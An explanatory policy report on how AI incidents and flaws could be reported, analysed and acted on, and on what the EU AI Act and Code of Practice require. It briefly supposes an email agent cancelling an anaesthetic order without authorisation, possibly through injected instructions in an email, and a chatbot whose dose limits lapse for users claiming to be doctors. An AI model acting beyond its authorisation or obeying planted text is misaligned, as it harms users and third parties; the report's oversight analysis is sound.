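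These collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred, but much less useful for learning how often, because an event normally has to interest a journalist before it is included. The pharmacy incident would probably never appear. The Medicare breach could not have appeared until someone made it public, months after it happened. A rise in entries might mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that newspapers and volunteers are paying more attention.

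The entries also lack detail. A news story about a chatbot's dangerous answer may not give the model version, the full conversation or the settings, and the people who run the databases have no power to demand them from the developer. Wei and Heim conclude that such collections often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. Eight of the nine industries they studied had other reporting systems besides independent databases.

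### Flaws that have not yet hurt anyone

If a researcher finds that a chatbot drops its dose limits for anyone claiming to be a doctor, the researcher has no injury to report, so an incident database may have no place for the finding. Proposals in 2025 tried to fill this gap. Wei and Heim point to work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues on "flaw disclosure", in which outsiders report weaknesses as well as harmful events, and on a standard format that companies could use to share reports. Gailmard and colleagues recommend borrowing a cybersecurity procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

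Under this procedure, the person who finds a weakness reports it privately, to the company responsible or to a coordinator. The coordinator helps work out which other companies have the same problem, and no one publishes the details until the companies have prepared repairs. In the United States the practice goes back to 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. The government's defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University then set up a centre that still coordinates such reports.

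A coordinator would be useful in AI because a trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards may work on several, and the researcher who finds it can't know every business that has built a product on the affected models. The coordinator could warn the developers, who could then warn their customers.

The procedure works less well when there is no reliable repair. An engineer can often correct the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a language model's failures are probabilistic and, as Wei and Heim note, harder to fix in the model itself. A developer might reduce the dose failure from one conversation in ten to one in a thousand, then ask the researcher to stay silent until it has dealt with the rest. The coordinator would need a publication deadline, with exceptions for details that would mainly help attackers. It might also need a separate channel for experts, whose reports include technical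 evidence that a public form would not collect.

### Objections to open reporting

The most common worry about letting anyone report is that useful reports will get lost among complaints about slow replies and wrong football scores. Gailmard and colleagues take this worry seriously, and would at first require developers to report only a narrow set of severe events, leaving lesser harms to voluntary reports. This limits the burden on developers, but someone still has to read the public's reports.

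Accepting public reports only of actual harm would reduce the volume but lose too much information. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody. If AI followed the same pattern, a harm-only form would cut the number of reports by about four-fifths and exclude nearly every near miss. It would be better to accept the near misses and put the effort into sorting them, since officials don't have to investigate every report.

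False reports are a harder problem. A competitor could invent failures, or a campaign group could persuade 500 people to describe the same conversation. A reporting body can ask for a copy of the conversation and the time it took place, then have the developer check its logs. It can also treat 500 identical reports as one lead. Anonymous reports are harder to check because officials can't ask follow-up questions. Confidential reporting, in which the body knows who the reporter is but tells nobody else, protects reporters less than anonymity does, but it produces better evidence. Confidentiality is probably the right default for users, while employees may need the option of full anonymity.

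But developers have an interest in how these checks turn out. A company could say it has no record of the conversation, and the user could not prove otherwise. In serious cases the reporting body would need an auditor to look at the logs, so open reporting depends partly on auditing access.

User reports raise privacy problems because the most useful evidence is often the conversation itself. A report about bad medical advice may reveal the user's illness, and perhaps a relative's too. The user can choose to share their own details, but the relative hasn't agreed to share theirs. A public body can limit the intrusion by asking only for the relevant part of the conversation and publishing summaries without names. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues surveyed allow some public access to their data, though some release only totals or anonymised reports. Limiting access in this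 way makes it harder for outside researchers to reanalyse the cases, but that seems acceptable when people with embarrassing problems would otherwise not report them.

The hardest objection is that a user's report can't show what caused the harm. If a teenager harms himself after months of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have made things worse, made no difference or even delayed the harm. His parents can't know which, and neither can an official who reads their report. Gailmard and colleagues accept that it is hard to judge cause from reports without figures on how people use the system. That is a good reason not to fine a company or withdraw a product because of reports alone, but a weaker reason to refuse the reports, because somebody has to describe a possible connection before anyone can investigate it. In a case like this, the first person to suspect one is likely to be a parent.

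## How does a reporting system turn reports into findings and action?

Before a report can lead to action, someone has to decide whether it qualifies, ask for missing details, compare it with earlier reports, find out what went wrong and tell someone who has the power to fix the problem. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe these systems by seven features: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives.

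A reporting system's goal largely determines the rest of its design. The system can aim at learning, so that a failure does not happen again, or at accountability, so that whoever caused the harm answers for it. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

### One system for learning, one for enforcement

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. By 2023 it had received more than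 two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year.

Gailmard and colleagues trace the FDA's systems for drugs and medical devices to Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine that killed more than 100 people in the 1930s. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962 it also required them to report adverse reactions.

| | NASA's aviation system | The FDA's drug and device systems |
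|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports | Aviation staff | Manufacturers, healthcare providers and patients |
| Who receives reports | A body that does not regulate airlines | The regulator |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | For manufacturers, but not for patients |
| Protection for reporters | NASA removes identifying details; shield from civil liability and, with exceptions, from FAA penalties | Shield from civil liability for healthcare providers who report voluntarily |
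| What can follow | NASA publishes anonymised information | The FDA can investigate, issue warnings and act against a product |

The FDA has more power than NASA to act on a report, but it can still miss a hazard. In 1998 academics and regulators set up a partnership called RADAR to investigate suspected drug reactions. According to Gailmard and colleagues, RADAR found harmful reactions to cancer treatments and anticoagulants that neither clinical trials nor the existing reporting systems had detected. Its work led to FDA warnings and new labels. RADAR's researchers investigated individual cases closely, which takes more than a database of reports.

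Measuring under-reporting is hard because it requires a separate estimate of how many events occurred. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Reporting of AI incidents is unlikely to be as complete, since a user may never discover that a chatbot's answer was wrong. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

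Many proposals for AI take the aviation system as their model. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggests a voluntary hub at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works closely with companies but does not regulate them. A neutral body is also useful because a regulator may avoid asking for reports that make its own work look bad.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, which compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the few companies that joined the railway version of ASRS later left because they thought it ineffective. Aviation doesn't rely only on voluntary reports, since airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA. For AI, it would make sense to have developers report severe incidents to a regulator and to let employees and users report everything else to a neutral body.

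### What qualifies, and what the form asks

Suppose the manager of a dental practice lets an AI agent tidy her inbox, and it cancels a standing order for anaesthetic. The supplier calls to check, she restores the order, and no patient is affected. She then looks for somewhere to report the incident.

A reporting system that accepts only serious harm would exclude near misses, and one that accepts any problem might bury them among other reports. Another option is to define an incident by what the AI system did, for example "an agent took an action its user had not authorised". This would include near misses of that kind without including every other problem.

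Compulsory reporting needs especially precise definitions. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents car makers had to hand over, the companies sent confusing answers and denied that the defects affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied.

Clear reporting duties can change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite research which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 per cent on average in US states that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful. But precise definitions go out of date, so Gailmard and colleagues recommend reviewing them regularly. California has amended its data breach law several times, for instance to cover biometric data such as fingerprints.

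The manager may have trouble finding a form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many researchers who look for such flaws didn't know where to report them. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. A longer form gives analysts more information, but fewer people will finish it.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The dental manager probably knows the name of her email assistant but nothing about the model inside it, so the form has to accept "don't know".

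Longpre and colleagues built their own form, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

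Forms also differ in how much they ask about causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe an OECD framework that asks reporters to say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error. These categories make reports easier to count, but the manager filing the report can't know which applies. A better form would ask her what she saw and leave the cause to an investigator.

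### Sorting, merging and passing on

The FDA classifies adverse events by how serious the outcome was, whether the effect had been seen before, and whether the evidence suggests the product caused it. The cancelled order would score low on seriousness, but it might be the first report of its kind. A reporting body that sorted only by seriousness would rank every near miss last, so novelty should count for a lot. Recipients also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because a public flaw is more urgent, but only two of the 12 forms included this question.

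Merging duplicates affects every later count. If the supplier also reports the cancelled order, there are two reports of one event, but if another practice's agent cancels an order the following week, that is a second event, perhaps with the same cause. The reporting body should keep all the original reports and link them by event and by suspected fault, so that analysts can count either. Incidents in the AI Incident Database had about five reports each on average in 2023, so a count of those reports would mainly measure press coverage.

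The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI incidents through existing channels where possible, so reports of faulty medical devices would go to the FDA and reports of aviation incidents to ASRS. The organizations behind these channels have the relevant expertise and often the legal power to act. But no agency is responsible for an email assistant, and dividing the work among agencies has drawbacks. In US cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

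One compromise is a single entry point like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which receives reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the agency responsible. This would suit general-purpose AI because users often don't know which company or agency to notify about a failure.

A central store of unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues avoid this by letting people create a report and send it to several recipients without keeping a central copy. However, some recipient would still have to collect the reports before anyone could look for patterns across them.

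### What a cluster of reports can show

Suppose the reporting body holds 2,000 reports about the model behind the manager's assistant, and 40 of them mention unauthorised actions. It also holds 12,000 reports about all other models, and 60 of those mention unauthorised actions. Drug safety analysts compare such figures with the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of one product's reports that mention a problem by the share for all other products:

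(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (60 ÷ 12,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4

If this model's reports had followed the same pattern as other models' reports, about 10 would have mentioned unauthorised actions, but 40 did. If the reports are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of actual to expected reports runs from about 2.7 to 6. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, which is a good reason to start an inquiry.

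A ratio of 4 doesn't show that the model takes unauthorised actions four times as often as others, because the calculation doesn't account for how much people use each model. Suppose people held 400 million sessions with this model and 300 million with all the others. Users would then have reported an unauthorised action once in every 10 million sessions with this model and once in every 5 million with the others. This model's reporting rate would be half that of the others, but its ratio would still be 4 because its users reported so few other problems. Even these rates would measure reports rather than harm, since nobody knows how many users didn't report problems.

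Publicity could also produce the ratio. If a newspaper describes how the model deleted someone's files, 30 readers might then report similar experiences. Without those reports, the count would be 10 out of 1,970 and the ratio about 1. The readers may all be telling the truth, but no such article prompted users of other models to report their experiences.

Or the comparison may be unfair. If 9,000 of the 12,000 other reports concern chatbots that can only talk, the right comparison is with the remaining 3,000. Sixty reports out of 3,000 is 2 per cent, and the ratio is again 1.

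An analyst can check the dates and the types of product in an afternoon. Usage is harder to check because developers hold the figures, so a reporting law should require them to supply those figures. A low ratio doesn't prove that a model is safe, because if every model takes unauthorised actions equally often, each will have a ratio near 1, however serious the problem.

AI also lacks an agreed way to analyse incident data or compare it over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

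### Harm that falls on one group

A total for all users can hide a problem that affects only some of them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use individual reports to find groups that a system harms disproportionately. Any combination of recorded features can define a group, such as women over 65 who use the system in Spanish.

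The method is a sequential hypothesis test, so analysts can update the result as each report arrives and stop when the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every report would make a false alarm much more likely. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests 200 groups at the usual 5 per cent level and none is worse off, about ten will look worse off by chance. Dai and colleagues use a standard correction, which in effect requires stronger evidence for each group.

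In tests on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem. This is encouraging, but a method is easier to judge on cases where the answer is known than on a new AI product.

The results also depend on who reports. Suppose people over 65 make up 10 per cent of a health chatbot's users and file 30 per cent of the reports about bad advice. They may receive bad advice three times as often as their share of users would suggest, or they may be more willing to complain. Dai and colleagues set out conditions on reporting behaviour under which analysts can infer actual harm from reports, but an agency would need separate evidence that those conditions held. The reporting form would also have to ask for personal details such as age and language, which would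 make it longer and more intrusive.

### From a signal to a repair

An investigator now has to find out why the agents acted without permission. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for incidents involving AI agents that covers the system (including its training), the circumstances, and errors in how the agent handled the task. In the dental case, the model's training might have rewarded it too much for clearing an inbox. The supplier's email might have contained text that the agent took for an instruction, or the agent might have misread a request to cancel reminders. An investigator can't choose between these explanations without logs of what the agent read and did. The reporting body should therefore be able to tell companies to preserve the logs as soon as a serious report arrives.

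The investigator could work for a regulator or for a separate body. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim think that this and the access to information that participants receive help it get companies to cooperate. But such a board can only recommend changes, so if a company refuses to make them, a regulator has to enforce them.

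The manager should get at least an acknowledgement and, later, a short account of what the investigators found. Otherwise she has little reason to report the next failure. Croxton and colleagues suggest rewarding companies more directly, by giving those that contribute reports earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. A company could keep its report out of the shared data, but would then lose the early access.

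Publishing the findings lets other companies check for the same fault. It also helps outside researchers, who have searched the FDA's public database for drug interactions and rare reactions that nobody had noticed. If a report describes a security flaw, coordinated disclosure should come before publication.

Once a problem is found, someone must fix it. Reports to the FDA have contributed to product recalls. In cybersecurity, a warning can be enough. Under a pilot programme that began in 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and Gailmard and colleagues report that this led to the mitigation of over three million vulnerabilities. Those organisations were protecting themselves, but an AI developer may be less willing to limit a popular agent when the harm falls on others, such as people whose orders it sometimes cancels.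 Gailmard and colleagues argue that lawmakers could at least use reports to see where existing agencies lack the power to act.

### Liability, raw reports and staff

People often don't report incidents because they fear the report will be used as evidence against them. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opposing lawyers could not obtain the reports. The objection to this protection is that a careless company could escape the consequences of an incident by reporting it.

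The law can avoid this by protecting the report without excusing the conduct it describes. If the agent's mistake had injured a patient, the patient's lawyer could not use the company's report in court but could still demand the logs and question the staff. Gailmard and colleagues would also shield companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. That is reasonable for near misses and voluntary reports, but harder to justify for severe incidents that developers must report anyway, since penalties for not reporting can motivate developers to report them.

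Wei and Heim warn that liability may also lead companies to keep fewer records, if they expect the records to be used in court, so a reporting duty needs a record-keeping duty alongside it. Employees need a different kind of protection, because they are more likely to fear dismissal than a lawsuit. Croxton and colleagues would bar employers from blocking staff reports or retaliating against staff who make them.

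Raw reports are easy to misuse. In the example above, a rival could truthfully advertise that unauthorised actions make up four times as large a share of the model's reports, and few customers would ask about the number of sessions. Keeping the data secret would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't check the agency's conclusions. The agency could instead publish the data with duplicates linked, unverified reports marked and usage figures beside the totals. Some people would still quote the numbers misleadingly, but anyone could use the published data to correct them.

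The objection about capacity is harder to answer. Croxton and colleagues roughly estimate, from the funding of other federal programmes, that their hub would cost $10–25 million a year. The US AI Safety Institute's entire budget for 2024 was $10 million.

Following up on reports would take more staff time than sorting them, by a rough estimate. If the 14,000 reports in the example arrived in one year and each took 20 minutes to read and sort, that would take about 4,700 hours, or three full-time employees. If one report in 20 then needed two days of follow-up, those 700 cases would take 11,200 hours, or seven more employees. Full investigations would take additional time, and the people able to do them could earn far more at a developer.

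Software could do much of the initial screening of reports, but it would make mistakes, so the agency would have to check a random sample of those the software rejected.

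## What does the EU AI Act require in their place?

The claim that the EU AI Act omits both safeguards comes from an August 2024 post by Bommasani and colleagues. They wrote that the Act's requirements for models with systemic risk include neither model access for independent third-party auditors nor adverse event reporting "from parties beyond model developers", such as users. That wording is accurate, but the heading above it is not, because it states that there is no adverse event reporting, while the same post lists incident reporting among developers' duties.

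### How the Stanford group counted

Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements in the Act's rules on general-purpose models and classified each by whether it required disclosure or action, who would receive the information, and which developers it covered. Most were disclosures to governments or to companies that build products on a model, and only one, a summary of the training data, was a disclosure to the public. The requirements to act applied almost entirely to developers of models with systemic risk, a category that covered an estimated eight models from seven developers at the time.

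A later paper, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, counts 31 requirements. It classes 87 per cent of them, or about 27, as disclosures, and again finds that only one of these is public. The total probably depends on how finely the coder divides each article.

The group coded only the developers' obligations in Articles 51 to 56, so its method misses two routes in later articles. An outside expert could gain access to a model through a power the Act gives to officials, and a user could raise a problem through a right to complain. The claim may therefore be correct about developers' duties, but it doesn't settle whether outsiders have any way to examine a model or report on it.

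### What developers must do

The EU has since amended the Act through a July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text, which keeps the extra duties for models with systemic risk in Article 55. Developers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

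Article 55 doesn't specify who should carry out the evaluation, so a developer can do it alone. It also doesn't require developers to give auditors access or to accept reports from users, so the Stanford claim still holds on both points.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore unclear whether a developer in OpenAI's position would have to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model powered most of the agents. The developer could argue that the exclusion applies. A regulator could reply that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Article 55 expressly mentions risks arising from development.

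### What the AI Office can inspect

The Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, strong powers to inspect models. Article 91 lets it demand a developer's documents. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and can request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

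A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

An outside expert could therefore get deeper access under Article 92 than most evaluators have had by agreement. The developer also would not choose the expert, which avoids the main fault of the old system in Gujarat. But the Commission decides whether any evaluation happens, so a developer can release a model and keep it on the market for years without anyone from outside examining it. Article 92 also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The Stanford proposal would also have had the AI Office approve auditors, but it would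 have made giving them access a standing duty of the developer.

Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and may appoint "independent external experts and auditors" to help. These appointments are also optional, and they apply to the finished product rather than the underlying model.

How often the AI Office uses these powers will depend partly on its staff. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the amendments, estimated that the new tasks of supervising AI systems and running a test environment for companies would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other Commission work. The estimate therefore doesn't cover evaluations of frontier models.

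### Who else can raise an alarm

People outside the developer have several ways to alert the authorities, though each is narrower than adverse event reporting.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A business that builds on a model | Complain that the developer has broken the Act (Article 89) | Must say which provisions the developer broke |
| The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | Send the AI Office an alert (Article 90) | Must give reasons to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
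| Anyone | Complain to a national authority that someone has broken the Act (Article 85) | Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models |
| An employee | Report a breach with the protection of EU whistleblower law (Article 87) | Covers breaches of the Act, not every safety problem |

Most of these routes require the complainant to allege that someone has broken the law, whereas an adverse event report only has to describe what happened. If a pharmacy's chatbot starts confusing two medicines after the developer updates the model, the pharmacy can complain under Article 89. But it must name the provisions that the developer infringed, and making a model worse at telling medicines apart does not obviously infringe any.

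The nurse who hears about the paracetamol overdose is in a similar position. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can investigate a developer's own chatbot after an Article 85 complaint from a member of the public. But the nurse would need grounds to think the developer had broken the Act. A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the nurse is unlikely to know whether the developer has neglected its duties under Article 55.

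The scientific panel is the exception, because it can warn of a risk without alleging a breach. If nurses and pharmacists sent their accounts to the panel, it might notice a pattern and send an alert. The Act does not set up a channel for these accounts, so this would depend on the panel's initiative.

The Act has more detailed rules on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, mainly those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control. Under Article 73, the company that provides the system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can send an incomplete report first, much as Wei and Heim recommend. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

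These reports also come from companies. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. They will now apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 will have little effect before then.

The EU has some of the groundwork for a wider reporting system. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission must publish a list of such models and keep it current. Guha and colleagues argued that reporting depends on such registration. An EU form for reports from the public could therefore let people choose a model from this list.

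### Outside assessment of high-risk systems

Guha and colleagues state that the Act requires third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. This is true of only some of them. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43 sets different rules for different systems:

- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied official European standards or if none exist. A provider that has applied them in full can assess itself.
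- **Systems for the other listed uses**, including education, hiring, credit and policing, need only an internal assessment by the provider.
- **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the rules for the product, which may or may not require an outside assessor.

Outside assessment could still be common for biometric systems at first, because their providers will have to use an outside assessor if suitable standards are still missing in December 2027. In its proposal of November 2025, the European Commission listed a lack of standards among the problems delaying the Act. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law.

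For hiring software, New York City's law requires an independent auditor, while the Act lets the company that makes the tool decide whether it complies. The Act is weaker in that respect, but it goes further by covering more than bias, including data quality and human oversight.

A provider of a biometric system can usually choose any notified body, the Act's term for an assessor. For high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission instead assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider pays. A notified body would gain less from being lenient under that arrangement, since it couldn't count on the provider to hire it again.

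None of this amounts to an audit of a frontier model, because Article 43 covers only "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for. "Systemic risk" is a separate category based on how powerful a model is.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the practical detail for frontier models is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which turns the short duties of Article 55 into specific commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

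The Code comes much closer than the Act to requiring outside scrutiny. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, companies that sign it must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality.

In return, signatories must give them "adequate access". The institute's examples include access to the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This goes far beyond what the public interface offers, but "adequate" is vague, and a developer may interpret it more narrowly.

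A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. The exemption is sensible for a slightly smaller version of a tested model, and it spares evaluators from repeating work. It is riskier for a model that scores about the same but was trained differently, because benchmarks may miss the circumstances in which that model fails.

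In the second situation, the signatory has made reasonable efforts but could not find a qualified evaluator. This will sometimes happen because there are so few evaluators. But the developer also influences whether anyone accepts, because it sets the deadline, the fee and the limits on publication. If it offers a week's work on poor terms and everyone declines, the AI Office will have to judge whether the effort was reasonable.

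The first draft of the Code was firmer. According to The Decoder, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties.

Even without the exceptions, external evaluation under the Code would not be a full audit. The evaluators don't have to check the developer's account of its own testing, and the developer normally chooses them.

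The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

These limits are much shorter than the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. They might not have helped in that case, because the Australian government considered the impact relatively minor and a report under the Code would have gone to the EU authorities.

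The Code also expects signatories to make it easier for users, businesses and other third parties to report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities. This provides some of what the Stanford group wanted, but it covers only serious incidents and does not oblige the EU to run a public reporting platform. If a user reports an event to the developer, the developer decides whether it is serious enough to pass on. The AI Office would then receive the user's account only through the developer, which has an interest in how that account is presented.

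### What is binding, and who has signed

The Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed as adequate. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting describe their chapter as one way to comply with some of the Act's duties.

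Signing still has legal consequences. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories "streamlined compliance", and the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means. It could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies Article 55, since the article does not mention outside evaluators, and the Commission would decide whether to accept that argument.

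Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), and the AI Office had set up a group to help them apply the Code consistently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had also signed.

The number of companies that signed the code overstates how many have promised to use external evaluators. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall into the systemic-risk category. xAI signed only that chapter, so it accepted the commitments on evaluation and incidents but not those on copyright and transparency. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

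The Code may also influence companies and governments outside the EU. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide. It called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

Bommasani and colleagues contrast the AI Act's lack of "third-party researcher access to models" with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The comparison is loose, however, because the law does not let researchers obtain a platform's recommendation software and run experiments on it.

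The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be access to records of real conversations, with personal details removed. Researchers could use these records to measure how often users encounter failures, but they would still need access to the model itself to test for hidden abilities.

A different part of the Digital Services Act is a better precedent. It requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The AI Act has no such requirement for the most powerful models. The platforms pay their own auditors, as companies did under Gujarat's old system, but the audits show that EU law already treats regular outside audits as a reasonable demand on large technology companies.

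### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until August 2027 to comply.

In early October 2026 these powers were only two months old, too short a time to judge how well they work. The procedure is slow by design. The AI Office may begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer. A formal request must give reasons and a deadline, and before imposing a fine the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for selecting independent experts. Nobody will know how much access "appropriate technical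 means" gives these experts until they have carried out some evaluations.

The Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

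## Why did the EU AI Act leave both out?

None of the negotiating documents described below gives an official reason for leaving out either safeguard, and the Stanford researchers who recorded the omission in August 2024 did not explain it. The final talks were private, so the available evidence comes from drafts, position papers and press reports. These show who supported or opposed outside scrutiny and roughly when the wording changed, but any account of why negotiators chose the final text is an inference.

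### How auditing access weakened from draft to draft

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on a text. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not explicitly cover foundation models, the usual term at the time for general-purpose models. According to a Council note, the governments chose to regulate general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk systems, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later.

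After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Parliament went further. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, added Article 28b on foundation models. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) counted 22 requirements for foundation model developers in the text. One would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks "with the support of independent experts", in the paraphrase of *A law for foundation models*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy site. Such experts would help a developer assess its risks, whereas an auditor would check the developer's account. The same analysis treated third-party oversight as undecided and likely to be among the most heated subjects of the coming talks.

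Those talks, known as trilogues, were between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. In early October 2023, the Commission suggested dividing foundation models into two tiers. According to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), the extra duties for the upper tier might include "third-party audits ('red-teaming')". The Commission made the suggestion orally, and Open Future was repeating a newsletter's account of a press report.

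Spain, which was chairing the Council, put a fuller plan in writing later that month. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan in a statement from the European AI Forum, an association of European AI companies. All foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, which Spain proposed to define by computing power, would also undergo external red-teaming by "vetted red-testers". A third category covered systems with very large numbers of users.

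On 7 November, Spain proposed rules for enforcement. By then, "internal or qualified external red teams" could test the most powerful models, according to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin. If both summaries are accurate, external testing had become optional within weeks.

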